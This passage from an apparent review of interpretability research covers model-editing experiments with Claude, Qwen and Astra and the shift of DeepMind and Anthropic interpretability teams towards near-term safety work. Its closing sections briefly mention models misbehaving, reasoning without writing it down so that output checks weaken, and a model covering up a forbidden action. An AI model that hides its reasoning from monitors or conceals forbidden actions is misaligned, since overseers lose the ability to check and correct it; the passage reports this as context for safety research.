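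Kundu's replication is the most informative about whether a successful repair shows understanding. With 10, 25 and 50 test passes, Claude raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% respectively. It changed the output rather than the loop direction, making Qwen's choice of words more random and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21%. Two unrelated edits fixed the same problem, so a successful repair is poor evidence that the repairer has found the cause of the fault.

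### Written weights and learned weights

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on a much wider range of small networks. The benchmark has 210 tasks that require a model to build, repair, merge, convert or analyse networks. Astra could write analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train or fit anything. It passed 83% of 1,461 attempts.

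The important difference was where the weights came from. Astra passed all 478 attempts on networks whose weights a program had written. In one task, a network of about 20 units contained six counters with disguised wiring, and Astra had to say after how many steps the outputs would repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, so running the network until it repeated was impractical. Astra instead read each counter's period from the weights and worked out when all six would return to their start together. Counters with periods of 4 and 6, for example, do so after 12 steps.

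Almost all the failures, 241 of 243, involved learned weights. Most tasks came in a series of increasing difficulty:

| Type of network | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights written by a program | 100% | 100% |
| Learned weights, answer does not depend on unseen data | 100% | 84% |
| Learned weights, answer depends on unseen data | 78% | 55% |

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani made tasks harder until Astra began to fail, so the table shows where its performance drops, not how it would do on networks in general. The 84% figure is also based on only six groups of tasks. Still, it fits the results on decompiling, since reading weights works best when they contain an exact method.

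One task Astra failed was to make a classifier treat two similar breeds of pet as one class, without seeing any photographs. Astra averaged the two breeds' weights or did something close to it, and its edits failed on all ten networks. Taking the larger weight for each feature worked on eight. Suppose a photograph has the features (1, 0), the weights for the two breeds are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and those for some other class are (3, 0). Averaging the breeds' weights gives (2, 2) and a score of 2, so the classifier picks the other class, which scores 3. Taking the larger weights gives (4, 4) and a score of 4. When the researchers told Astra that the features are never negative, it found the larger-weight rule itself.

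This limit may not last. Astra passed 43% of 30 attempts, chosen because it had done badly on such tasks, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97%. But the networks were small, and editing a classifier correctly is easier than explaining everything it does. *WeightBench* (2026) finds that models still lack the precision to patch or compress large language models without seriously damaging them.

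### Is full reverse engineering a realistic aim?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared the goal to an MRI scan that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He wrote that this had often felt very distant, but that several breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter for safety now, measuring progress on tasks with testable results. Smith describes this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had earlier found sparse autoencoders discouraging, because simpler methods did better at tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, argues for the same change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

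Leo Gao, who worked on both OpenAI projects above, replied that month that full understanding was still worth pursuing. The sparse transformers are the best evidence for this view, since parts of them can be explained down to single weights, but the amount of compute they need is the best argument against it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models' mechanisms completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable check.

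These decisions do not show that full reverse engineering is impossible, because a team can have good reasons to drop a goal it still considers possible. Explaining why a model covered up a forbidden action requires finding only the few features that mattered in that case, while replacing the model with rules requires finding all of its features and the connections between them. The two largest teams working on the problem are no longer trying to find them all.
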